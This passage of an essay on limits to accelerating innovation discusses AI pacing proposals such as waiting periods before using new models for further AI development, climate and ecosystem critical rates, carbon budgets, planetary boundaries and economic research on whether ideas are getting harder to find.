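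On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, under the speed limit, a company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop further frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day version.

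Such a rule directly affects the generation time. Any fixed minimum prevents growth from becoming infinite, as Ord proved, but its practical effect depends on how long each round already takes. The table assumes that a company does nothing during the wait.

| Length of a round of AI development | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days (8% longer) | 270 days (50% longer) |
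| 60 days | 74 days (23% longer) | 150 days (2.5 times as long) |
| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 120 days (4 times as long) |

A 14-day wait would barely lengthen a six-month round, but a 90-day wait would lengthen it by half. Either wait would have much more effect if rounds became short, which is when a runaway feedback loop would be most dangerous. The company could continue its research with older models during the wait, so the actual slowdown would be smaller than these figures suggest.

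In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so six waits would total 84 days. He compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei proposes slowing to 85 when the driver should stop. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, also rejects pacing and wants an indefinite international moratorium on frontier development.

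The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the five principles but doubts that they could be enforced. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He adds that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Pacing also requires a measure of how fast AI is improving. In November, OpenAI proposed perplexity, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower value is better. It is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of what a model can do in the world, and companies could improve their models in later stages of training without changing their perplexity. Amodei prefers capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching improvements in safety, but he gives no values for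 them.

Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company is moving dozens of engineers, and later more than 100 others, from capabilities to safety and security, while smaller research projects continue. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

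A six-week delay is small compared with the acceleration itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's own earlier analysis had not found a sustained doubling. Outsiders can't fully check METR's result because Anthropic removed many details from the published version. If it is right, a year with a six-week halt to all development would still bring 92 weeks of progress at the previous year's pace. The halt would have to last half the year to bring the total back to 52.

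## How fast ecosystems and the climate system can adapt

A forest can spread only as fast as its trees mature and drop seed. The damage from climate change therefore depends on its speed as well as its size. Many natural systems could exist in a climate several degrees warmer than today's but would collapse if that climate arrived too quickly.

### A system that follows a moving target

Suppose that warming moves the climate zone that suits a forest northwards. Seedlings take root at the northern edge and old trees die at the southern one, so the forest follows the zone at some distance. Call this distance g and the speed of the zone v. The forest closes its gap at a rate of g/τ, where τ is its response time, the time it would need to close about 63 percent of the gap if the zone stood still. Then

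dg/dt = v − g/τ

The gap g stops growing when it reaches v·τ, where v is the zone's speed and τ is the forest's response time, because the forest is then moving as fast as the zone. If R is the widest gap the forest can survive, the critical rate is R/τ.

If a forest can survive a gap of 50 kilometres and has a response time of 100 years (both invented figures), its critical rate is half a kilometre a year. The zone moves 200 kilometres in total in every row of the table.

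| Speed of the zone | Time to move 200 km | What happens to the forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 km a year | 1,000 years | It trails by 20 km and survives |
| 0.4 km a year | 500 years | It trails by 40 km and survives |
| 1 km a year | 200 years | The gap passes 50 km after 69 years |
| 2 km a year | 100 years | The gap passes 50 km after 29 years |
| 10 km a year | 20 years | The gap passes 50 km after 5 years |

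The forest, unlike the people in the backlog example, moves faster the further behind it is, so its gap levels off if the zone's speed stays constant but never does if the zone keeps accelerating. If the zone's speed started at 0.1 kilometres a year and doubled every ten years, it would exceed the critical rate in year 23. The gap would not reach 50 kilometres until about year 53, so anyone who waited for the forest to collapse would learn of the danger about thirty years late.

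When the zone moves very fast, the forest's survival depends instead on how far the zone moves in total. At 10 kilometres a year, the forest has hardly moved by the time the zone is 51 kilometres away. The forest would survive any shift of less than 50 kilometres, however sudden.

In *Tipping points in open systems* (2011), Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues derive the rule for steady change in systems with any number of variables. They call the widest survivable gap the tipping radius. With several variables, they can usually give only a speed that is certainly safe and another that is certainly too fast. Between those speeds, the outcome depends on the path of the change.

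### Rate-induced tipping

A tipping point is usually a level, such as a temperature at which an ice sheet can no longer sustain itself. Random disturbances can also push a system out of a safe state. Ashwin and colleagues describe a third mechanism, rate-induced tipping, in which the safe state never disappears but moves too fast for the system to follow. One of their examples is

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

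Here x is the state of the system, λ is an outside condition such as temperature, and μ is a positive constant. For any fixed λ, the system has a safe state at x = −λ − √μ, to which it returns after a small disturbance. It also has an edge at x = −λ + √μ, beyond which x grows to infinity.

If λ rises at a steady speed s, substituting y = x + λ gives dy/dt = y² − μ + s, which has resting points at y = ±√(μ − s). With μ = 1, the safe state and the edge lie at −1 and +1 when λ is still, and at −0.5 and +0.5 when s is 0.75. They meet when s reaches 1. At any higher speed there is no safe state, and x grows without limit from every starting point. A study that tested only fixed values of λ would miss this, because the system has a safe state at each of them.

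A system just over its critical rate could look healthy for a long time before it runs away. If it starts from its old safe state, it takes about 30 units of time to run away when s is 1.01, compared with about 2.4 when s is 2.

Dividing tolerance by response time also overestimates the critical rate here. The edge is 2√μ away from the safe state, and the response time for small disturbances is 1/(2√μ), so the rule gives a critical rate of 4μ. The true value is μ, because the pull towards the safe state weakens as the system moves away from it.

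Peat soils may behave in a similar way. Microbes give off heat as they break down dead plants, as in a garden compost heap, and they work faster when they are warm. If the air warms slowly, the extra heat escapes through the surface while the peat gradually loses carbon, but if it warms fast enough, the microbes produce heat faster than it can escape and the peat keeps heating itself. Catherine Luke and Peter Cox called this the compost-bomb instability in 2011. In simple models, it requires sustained warming of around 10 °C a century.

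The world as a whole is warming more slowly than that. It warmed by 0.05 °C per decade from 1880 to 1970, 0.19 °C from 1970 to 2010 and 0.36 °C from 2010 to 2024, according to a report in *BioScience* covered in CBS News' *Climate change pushed Earth to its limits in 2026* (2026). The last period is short and ended in unusually hot years, so its rate probably overstates the underlying trend. But much of the world's peat lies in the far north, which is warming several times faster than the average. The evidence for compost bombs still comes mainly from models, so nobody can say how close northern peat is to its critical rate.

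### How fast a population can evolve

A species that can't move with its climate may still evolve to suit the new one. In 1993 the biologists Michael Lynch and Russell Lande calculated how fast an environment can change before a population fails to keep up. They considered a trait such as the temperature at which a fish grows best. As the water warms, the most favourable value of the trait shifts, and fish far from that value leave fewer offspring. Over generations, the population's average shifts in the same direction but lags behind the most favourable value.

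For a large population, the critical rate is approximately

v_c = G·√(2m/W)

- G is the part of the variation in the trait that offspring inherit.
- m is the growth rate per generation of a perfectly adapted population.
- W expresses how lenient selection is. When W is large, animals with an unfavourable trait lose few offspring.

The response time in this model is W/G generations. The tolerance, the gap at which the population can no longer replace itself, is √(2mW). Dividing the tolerance by the response time gives the formula. If G = 0.4, W = 20 and m = 0.5, with the trait measured in standard deviations, the response time is 50 generations and the tolerance is about 4.5 standard deviations, so the population can follow a change of up to about 0.09 standard deviations per generation. More lenient selection lowers this rate because it lengthens the response time more than it widens the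 tolerance.

Generation time matters most when comparing species. With these values, an insect species that breeds once a year could keep up with a change of 0.09 standard deviations a year, and a tree species with 50-year generations only about 0.002. Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended the model in 1995 to populations of limited size. These do worse because small populations lose inherited variation by chance, and a run of bad years can drive them extinct even when the average rate of change is tolerable.

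In 2013, Ignacio Quintero and John Wiens compared past rates of evolution with projected climate change. They used family trees of 540 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals to estimate how fast the climates those species live in had changed as the species evolved. The typical rate was less than 1 °C per million years. To match the warming projected for this century, species would have to evolve more than 10,000 times as fast.

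That figure measures how fast species did evolve, not how fast they could have, so it is not a critical rate. Over millions of years, evolution in one direction often cancels evolution in the other, which makes the long-run average slow. When the last ice age ended, the world warmed by roughly 5 °C in 10,000 years, equivalent to 500 °C per million years, and most plants and small animals survived, largely by moving. Recent warming, at 0.36 °C per decade, is about seventy times faster than that. Farms and cities now also block many of the routes species could take, so the ice-age record gives only limited reassurance.

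### Carbon and mass extinctions

The geophysicist Daniel Rothman looked for a critical rate for the whole planet in *Thresholds of Catastrophe in the Earth System* (2017) by studying 31 disturbances of the carbon cycle over the past 542 million years. He estimated how much carbon had entered the oceans in each, and how quickly, from a shift in the ratio of two forms of carbon in the rocks. Four of the five great mass extinctions crossed a threshold that most of the other disturbances did not.

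Rothman's threshold depends on how long a disturbance lasts. It is a rate for disturbances much longer than about 10,000 years, because the oceans have time to respond, and a total amount for shorter ones. The same distinction applies to the forest example, for the same reason. Human emissions are a short disturbance, and Rothman put the critical amount at about 310 billion tonnes of carbon added to the oceans, with an uncertainty of about 50% either way.

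The oceans have absorbed very roughly 190 billion tonnes of carbon since 1850, including 3.2 billion in 2025 according to *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026), an annual scientific assessment. At the 2025 rate, the total would reach 310 billion in the early 2060s. It passed the lower end of Rothman's range some years ago and would not reach the upper end until after 2100. Rothman did not expect extinctions to follow immediately, because the disruption might take 10,000 years to play out.

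There are good reasons to doubt Rothman's threshold. Five mass extinctions are a small sample. The same shift in the carbon isotope ratio of rocks can come from a little carbon from microbial methane or a lot from volcanic gas, because the methane changes the ratio far more per tonne. For many old events, the uncertainty in the dates is as long as the event. Huge volcanic eruptions accompanied several of the extinctions and did harm in ways other than releasing carbon. About 56 million years ago, trillions of tonnes of carbon entered the air and oceans. Many deep-sea species died out, but there was no general mass extinction. This is consistent with the threshold if the carbon was released slowly enough, but geologists disagree about how slowly that was.

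The general shape of the threshold is more credible than its position, because any system that takes time to respond and can tolerate only limited change will have a maximum safe rate for slow changes and a maximum safe size for fast ones.

### Where the carbon goes

Russell offers climate change as his main evidence that the planet is failing to keep up. He claims that people burn fossil fuels "thousands of times faster than the planet can reabsorb" the carbon dioxide. Later in the essay, he puts the figure for plants and oceans at hundreds of times.

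The carbon budget provides a check on both figures. In 2025 people released 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon, 10.5 billion from fossil fuels and cement and the rest from changes in land use such as deforestation. The land took up 3.6 billion tonnes and the oceans 3.2 billion, while 4.4 billion stayed in the air. The remaining 0.5 billion is a mismatch between the estimates. Emissions that year were less than twice the uptake by plants, soils and oceans. *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, puts average uptake over the past decade at 49 percent of emissions, so emissions were about twice the uptake over that period.

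Rock weathering is far slower. Rain containing dissolved carbon dioxide reacts with certain rocks, and rivers carry the products to the sea, where they end up as limestone. This removes about 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon a year, but that normally only balances what volcanoes release, so weathering has to speed up to remove the carbon people emit. The last row of the table shows the result if warming speeds it up by 10 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration.

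| Way of removing carbon | Billion tonnes a year | Emissions are larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Land and oceans together | 6.8 | 1.7 times |
| Oceans alone | 3.2 | 3.7 times |
| All rock weathering | about 0.1 | roughly 100 times |
| Extra weathering due to warming | about 0.01 | roughly 1,000 times |

Russell's "hundreds of times" is therefore wrong by a factor of more than fifty for plants and oceans. "Thousands of times" is defensible only for the permanent removal of extra carbon by rock, and is at the high end even there.

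The land and oceans absorb carbon in response to the excess in the air, so the more modest ratio does not mean that they are keeping up with emissions. Before industrialisation the air held about 278 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and in 2025 it held 425.6, an excess of about 315 billion tonnes of carbon. Dividing this by the yearly uptake of 6.8 billion tonnes gives a response time of about 46 years. If the response time and emissions both stayed constant, the concentration would level off at around 530 parts per million.

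The amount of carbon dioxide that the ocean and land absorb probably won't stay constant. Ocean water absorbs less as it warms and as it fills with carbon, and the carbon it has already absorbed makes it more acidic. Miljö & Utveckling's *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord* (2026) reports that uptake on land has been roughly flat since about 2000, and that current models may overestimate how much ecosystems will absorb. Land uptake also varies from year to year. In 2024 an El Niño, the warm phase of a Pacific climate cycle, weakened it so much that the atmosphere gained about 8 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly twice the 2025 figure. Land uptake recovered within a year, but CSIRO expects the El Niño of 2026 to have a similar effect in 2027.

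If emissions stopped, the oceans would absorb most of the excess carbon dioxide over centuries, and weathering would take more than 100,000 years to remove the last of it. Russell expected temperatures to rise for decades even if all burning ended at once. Climate scientists now expect little further warming from carbon dioxide in that case, because its continued uptake would roughly offset the warming still to come from past emissions.

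Russell also thought that methane from thawing tundra and the deep ocean would probably set off a runaway greenhouse. Even on the lower estimate, a runaway requires 10 percent more sunlight, which would increase the energy the Earth absorbs by about 24 watts per square metre. Globaia's *A Living Planet* (2026) puts the present human effect at 3.1 watts per square metre. Methane could make warming considerably worse and still fall far short of causing a true runaway.

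### Planetary boundaries

Carbon is only one of the pressures on the planet. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed boundaries for nine processes that keep the Earth in roughly the condition it has had for the past 11,700 years. The 2026 edition of the annual assessment, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), finds that people have crossed seven of them. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, lists how far:

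| Condition | Processes |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change, loss of species and ecosystem function, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, synthetic substances |
| Increasing risk | Loss of forest, changes to fresh water, ocean acidification |
| Within the boundary | Ozone layer, airborne particles (worldwide average) |

All seven crossed boundaries are getting worse. NDTV's *Earth Has Breached 7 Of 9 Planetary Boundaries, Scientists Warn* (2026) explains that crossing a boundary raises the risk of large and perhaps irreversible damage but does not necessarily cause immediate catastrophe. The count depends on where scientists set the boundaries, and they revise some of them in each edition.

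These boundaries do not directly measure the speed limits that Russell's argument depends on. The climate boundary of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide is a level, so a world that took a million years to reach 426 would also exceed it. Some of the others limit yearly flows. The boundary for species loss is the closest to a speed limit. Wong Hearing et al. (2026) set it at fewer than 10 extinctions per million species per year, and Globaia puts the present rate at 100. But extinctions result from change that was too fast or too large, and counting them doesn't distinguish the two.

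Slow responses can also make a system's current state look safer than it is. Globaia's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026) describes a tenth boundary, for the world's ice, snow and frozen ground, which Su and colleagues proposed in *Science* in November 2026. The land now carries 27.63 million billion tonnes of ice, slightly above the proposed minimum of 27.48. Past warming will melt at least 0.64 of that, leaving at most 26.99. Sea ice and snow respond to warming within years, but ice sheets take centuries, so people have in effect crossed this boundary long before the amount of ice falls below the minimum.

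### Innovation and environmental pressure

These critical rates do not limit innovation itself. A new mathematical proof adds no carbon to the air, and cheaper solar panels can reduce emissions. According to CSIRO, total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year in the last decade, down from 1.7 percent a year in the decade before, though few people would say that technology slowed down. Forty countries cut their fossil emissions significantly between 2016 and 2025 while their economies grew, up from 22 in the previous decade.

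Carbon dioxide keeps building up in the air even when emissions stay constant. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4 percent fall in fossil emissions for the year, but finds that clean energy isn't yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline. Pierre Friedlingstein, who coordinates the project's carbon budget, attributes about half of the fall to the war in Iran and the resulting oil shortage (We Demain, *Émissions de CO₂*, 2026).

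New solar and wind power and electric vehicles avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026. This offsets two-thirds of the increase that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, so emissions still grow by roughly 0.25 billion tonnes a year. If faster innovation doubled the growth of clean technology without changing demand growth, emissions would fall. If it doubled both, the annual rise in emissions would double to 0.5 billion tonnes. The effect on emissions depends on whether innovation speeds up clean energy more than it speeds up energy demand.

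Rapid construction is the most obvious way that growth could outpace ecosystems and the climate. A robot economy that doubled every year would need mines, steel, cement and land at a pace no ecosystem has experienced, even if its electricity were clean. After nine doublings of energy use, waste heat would eventually warm the Earth by 6 °C. About half of that warming, or 3 °C, would come from the last doubling, which is a single year's growth. A rapid acceleration of software research on existing computers would put far less pressure on the planet. Russell's spinning wheel fairly illustrates a system with a critical rate, but here the limit applies to the rate of environmental change, which the speed of innovation predicts poorly.

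A planetary limit also does not automatically slow innovation before the damage occurs. As with industrial accidents, the people who cause the harm may not be the ones who suffer it, and coral reefs can die without delaying the construction of chip factories. Wong Hearing et al. date the first breach of the boundary for ecosystem function to the late nineteenth century, when people began to take more than 10 percent of the world's plant growth. They now take between a fifth and a third, depending on the estimate. The years in between were the most inventive in history. Severe damage to harvests, water supplies or power grids would eventually disrupt research too, but some of the loss might be irreversible by then.

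Governments can enforce an environmental limit before the damage itself constrains growth, as they did for the ozone layer. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying it, and manufacturers developed substitutes for refrigerators and spray cans, so the treaty redirected innovation more than it slowed it. The layer is now back within its boundary, although Sangomla reports that its recovery has slowed and that ozone remains below its mid-twentieth-century level.

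## Whether innovation could stay at a maximum rate

Limits on energy, experiments or adaptation might end the acceleration. Innovation could then stay at its maximum rate, which Russell compares to a car holding its top speed. It could also keep growing by a steady percentage each year, or slow down until little is left to invent.

### Three ways for a speed-up to end

Suppose the archive's growth rate rises for years, then stops rising when the archive holds 1,000 entries and takes in 100 a year. The table shows how large the archive could be fifty years later, assuming growth compounds continuously.

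| What the yearly intake does | Entries in year 50 | Intake by then | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 10% a year | 148,413 | 14,841 a year | 10% |
| Stays the same | 6,000 | 100 a year | 1.7% |
| Shrinks by 5% a year | 2,836 | 8 a year | 0.3% |

If the growth rate stays constant, the archive grows exponentially and the intake keeps accelerating. If the intake stays constant, the archive grows linearly, like Russell's car at top speed. If the intake shrinks by a steady percentage, the archive approaches a ceiling of 3,000 entries, as on the upper part of an S-curve. Modis expects change as a whole to follow this last pattern, since the rate of change on his logistic curve of milestones peaked in the mid-1990s.

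Ord notes that a limit on the yearly increase would turn a steepening curve into a straight line, while a limit on the yearly percentage increase would turn it into an exponential. A minimum generation time could produce either, depending on what each generation adds. Suppose each generation of a chess program takes six months and adds 50 Elo points. Its rating grows linearly, by 100 points a year, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Russell's constant top speed is therefore not well defined without a chosen measure.

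### What a fixed research effort could sustain

The simplest way to picture a steady state is to keep research effort constant. The research equation then becomes dA/dt = c·A^(1−β), where β expresses how quickly ideas become harder to find. Its solution is

A(t) = A₀·(1 + β·g₀·t)^(1/β)

where A₀ is the starting level and g₀ the starting growth rate. After a long time A is roughly proportional to t^(1/β). The yearly amount therefore keeps rising if β is below 1, stays constant if β is exactly 1, and falls if β is above 1.

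| β | Entries after 50 years | Entries after 100 years | Intake in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32,000 | 243,000 | 8,100 a year |
| 0.5 | 12,250 | 36,000 | 600 a year |
| 1 | 6,000 | 11,000 | 100 a year |
| 3.4 | 2,340 | 2,845 | 8 a year |

Groth, Koch and Steger (2024), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, argue that economists should treat a family of curves as regular growth, instead of assuming that an economy either grows exponentially or stagnates. On each curve, the growth rate declines at a pace proportional to the growth rate itself, so faster growth fades more quickly.

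On all of these curves, even with β at 3.4, the archive eventually passes any size, though it might take thousands of years. Ord cautions that this result comes from the choice of formula. A power of A never reaches zero, so diminishing returns alone cannot stop growth in such a model, but growth could easily stop under a more flexible equation.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists estimate β by comparing how fast a technology improves with how many people work on improving it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, which it estimates by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

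For the whole American economy, they measure growth in total factor productivity, the output businesses get from a given amount of labour and equipment.

| | Computer chips, 1971–2014 | American economy, 1930–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth rate | 35% a year | 1.5% a year |
| Increase in research effort | more than 18-fold | 23-fold |
| Time for research productivity to halve | 10 years | 13 years |
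| β | 0.2 | 3.4 |

The version published in 2020 repeats the 18-fold figure and the general conclusion. Research productivity also mostly falls when measured by crop yields and by deaths from cancer and heart disease, although it rises on one of two measures for cotton. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this work alongside other studies.

Russell claims that innovation moves to a new field whenever an old one flattens. New fields did keep appearing, but research productivity for the whole economy still fell about 41-fold, and β was much higher than for chips alone. Bloom and colleagues consider the same possibility as Russell, that steam, electricity and semiconductors each ran into diminishing returns while new fields kept research as a whole productive. If that were so, research productivity for the economy would have stayed constant.

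With a fixed research effort, the two values of β also imply opposite trends in yearly gains. If chip companies had frozen their research staff in 2014, transistor density would still have risen about fourteenfold in ten years on this formula, with a larger gain each year than the year before. If the whole economy had frozen its research effort, productivity would have risen by only 45 percent in fifty years, instead of roughly doubling, and the yearly gain would have fallen to about two-fifths of its original size.

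Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why a constant percentage should be the benchmark, and Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Measured by absolute gains in density, chip ideas became far easier to find. Chip density rose about three-million-fold over the period, so the average researcher in 2014 added roughly 160,000 times as much density a year as one in 1971.

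Across the economy as a whole, each researcher's contribution fell even when measured by absolute gains in productivity rather than by growth rates. Productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s while its growth rate fell by a little less than half, so the yearly gain became about 1.7 times as large in absolute terms. Research effort rose 23-fold, so each researcher contributed about a fourteenth as much to that gain.

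Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity in rich countries grows in a straight line, by a yearly amount that has changed only a few times in several centuries. If he is right, rich economies have been moving at something like Russell's constant speed for decades, but they needed a rapidly growing research effort to maintain it. With β at 3.4, holding the yearly gain constant requires about 5.3 times as many researchers each time productivity doubles, and holding the percentage growth rate constant requires about 10.6 times as many.

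### Patents and growth

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that this method measures growth rather than ideas and assumes that the two rise together. They matched American patents to a census of all private employers from 1977 to 2021 to study how research leads to ideas separately from how ideas lead to growth.

Fort and colleagues found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending had risen. Earlier studies had reported a decline in patents per researcher. Fort and colleagues found a similar decline among publicly traded companies, but not among American firms as a whole. Doubling a firm's research budget was associated with about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 39 percent more by the 2010s, though this does not prove that the spending caused the patents.

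Fort and colleagues find that the connection between a firm's patents and its later growth held steady or strengthened. It should have weakened if patents had simply become easier to get. The part of growth that a firm's own patents do not explain declined, especially after 2002. The researchers suggest that firms may be benefiting less from each other's ideas.

This weakens the case that inventors are running out of ideas, but it has limits. Many useful ideas never become patents, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that those could be the ones getting scarcer. Their data also begin in 1977, after much of the decline that Bloom and colleagues report. And a patented idea that no longer spreads to other firms may have little effect on how fast life changes.

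### Disruptive papers and patents

Another dispute concerns whether new work still changes the direction of research. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by how later work cited them. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors should cite it without citing the papers it built on. The score is

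D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later works that cite only the new paper, b the number that cite both it and its references, and c the number that cite only the references. If these numbers are 6, 2 and 2, the score is 0.4. The highest possible score is 1 and the lowest is −1.

The average disruptiveness score of papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010, and that of patents fell by roughly 80 to 90 percent between 1980 and 2010. Yet the number of highly disruptive works per year stayed about the same. The averages fell because researchers published much more work that was less disruptive. By this measure too, science advanced at a steady rate while the number of scientists grew.

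Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that the decline in the averages came largely from faulty records. When a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, so the paper gets a perfect score of 1 if anyone cites it. Missing references are more common in old records, which makes old papers look more disruptive than they were. Holst and colleagues found that most of the decline disappears when papers with no listed references are excluded. Park and his colleagues replied in 2025 that a decline remains after they allow for the problem. Reference lists have also grown longer, which raises the chance that a later author cites both a paper and its sources. Because the score depends so much on how references are recorded and how many each paper lists, it is weak evidence for a slowdown in discovery.

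### More combinations than anyone can test

*Recombinant Growth* (1998), by the economist Martin Weitzman, gives the best-known reason to think that ideas will not run out. It treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, like the hybrids a plant breeder gets by crossing existing varieties. A stock of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the stock roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

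Suppose researchers start with 100 ideas and one pair in a hundred yields something useful. In the middle column of the table, they test every new pair each round. In the last column, they can test at most 5,000 pairs.

| Round | Ideas if researchers test every pair | Ideas if they test at most 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 212 | 200 |
| 3 | 324 | 250 |
| 4 | 624 | 300 |
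| 5 | 2,044 | 350 |
| 6 | 20,980 | 400 |

Growth soon becomes faster than exponential if testing is unlimited. With the limit, researchers add about 50 ideas a round indefinitely, while untested pairs keep accumulating. Weitzman concludes that people's capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth, more than a shortage of possible ideas does.

This is the clearest mechanism for Russell's maximum rate of innovation. A society with a fixed capacity for experiments would keep innovating at a constant rate, and if that capacity grew by a steady percentage, the rate of innovation would grow exponentially. Combining more than two ideas makes the surplus of possible combinations even larger. Twenty steps in a manufacturing process can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion different ways, more than five for every second since the Big Bang.

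The weak point is the assumption that one pair in a hundred always works. If researchers try the most promising pairs early, the success rate falls, and a constant number of tests produces fewer and fewer ideas. The number of combinations does not show how many are useful, since almost all orders of those twenty steps would probably produce scrap.

### Growing machine research effort

AI could supply the testing capacity, or at least the thinking that goes into it. If research effort grows by a steady percentage, productivity grows by that percentage divided by β (assuming that twice as many researchers do twice as much research). The ceilings on computing limit this growth to about 34 more doublings of research effort, on the earlier estimate. With β at 3.4, those 34 doublings would sustain ten doublings of productivity, or roughly a thousandfold increase.

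At today's growth rate, productivity would take more than 450 years to double ten times. If computing doubled every year, productivity would do so in 34 years, growing at a continuously compounded rate of about 20 percent a year. After that, research effort could no longer grow, and the formula for a fixed effort would apply.

| Years after research effort stops growing | Growth rate of productivity | Yearly gain compared with the peak |
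|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 23% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 1% |

The fast period would end abruptly, with productivity rising a thousandfold in 34 years and then only about sevenfold in the next thousand years. This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it extends a relationship from 85 years of American history far beyond the range of that data and leaves out both slow experiments and better algorithms. It does show that even a vast machine workforce may not keep innovation at its maximum rate once the workforce stops growing.

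Better algorithms could keep the effective workforce growing on a fixed stock of computers. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, however, growth then settles at a constant rate only if the return on research is exactly 1. If the return is 1.07, his central estimate for efficiency, each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate by about 5 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from a steady pace. If it is 0.45, the low end of his range, each doubling would eventually cut the growth rate by almost a third. A lasting plateau would otherwise need another cause, such as a minimum generation time.

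### A finite stock of discoveries

People can discover some things only once. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent, in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), took the acceleration of progress as a sign that it would soon end, because faster research would sooner exhaust what there is to find. He expected a long period of comfort and little ambition to follow. Stent's argument is nearly the reverse of Russell's, although both begin with the same steepening curve.

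If researchers make 2 percent of the remaining discoveries each year, they will have made half of them after 35 years and 90 percent after 115. If they work ten times as fast, they will reach 90 percent in less than twelve years. As long as the total number of possible discoveries is fixed, a higher maximum rate therefore shortens the period of fast innovation.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end of this process technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest that anyone could achieve. Its engines, medicines and computers would be nearly as good as they could ever be. The crew of the *Enterprise* might keep the same technology for years because nobody could improve it much.

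Nobody knows how many useful discoveries are possible. An immense number of possibilities does not guarantee endless improvement. Chess has more possible games than the observable universe has atoms, yet no player could do better than perfect play. Progress in a field can also stall long before it reaches such a limit. Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network may be far from the best way to use a given amount of computing. Researchers who exhaust one approach could still find a better one.

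The answer also depends on what counts as innovation. People at technological maturity could still write new songs, invent games and change their laws. Russell uses "novelty" broadly enough to include these, so the rate of change he describes could stay high even after technology stopped advancing. But new songs may not strain a society the way new weapons or lost occupations do.

### Cities and ever-faster innovation

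Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) argue in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* that a constant rate of innovation may be too slow for a society that keeps growing. They compared cities of different sizes and found that wages, patents and economic output rise more than in proportion to population. With a typical exponent of 1.15, a city twice as large produces about 2.2 times as much, or 11 percent more per person. Roads and cables rise less than in proportion, so large cities need less infrastructure per person.

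They then assumed that a city uses its output to maintain its present inhabitants and to add new ones:

dN/dt = (Y₀·N^b − R·N) / E

- N is the population.
- Y₀ sets the level of output, and b is the exponent.
- R is what it takes to maintain one person for a year.
- E is what it takes to add one person.

If b is below 1, the population levels off, as an animal stops growing at its adult size. If b is above 1 and the city starts out large enough, the population reaches infinity at a finite date. In practice, resources would run short before then. Output per person would drop, the city could no longer maintain its population, and the shrinking population would produce even less per person, leading to a collapse.

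A major innovation, such as steam power or computing, can prevent this by changing the constants and starting a new cycle of growth. But the time available in each cycle is roughly proportional to N^(1−b), so larger populations have less time before they need the next innovation. In his book *Scale* (2017), Geoffrey West, one of the researchers, compares repeated innovation to jumping from one accelerating treadmill to another that accelerates even faster.

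Suppose the first cycle lasts 50 years, the population doubles in each cycle, and b is 1.15. Each cycle then lasts about 90 percent as long as the one before, so the next three last 45, 41 and 37 years, and the whole infinite series of cycles would fit into about 506 years. The innovations meant to avoid a mathematical singularity would therefore have to meet Ord's Zeno condition themselves.

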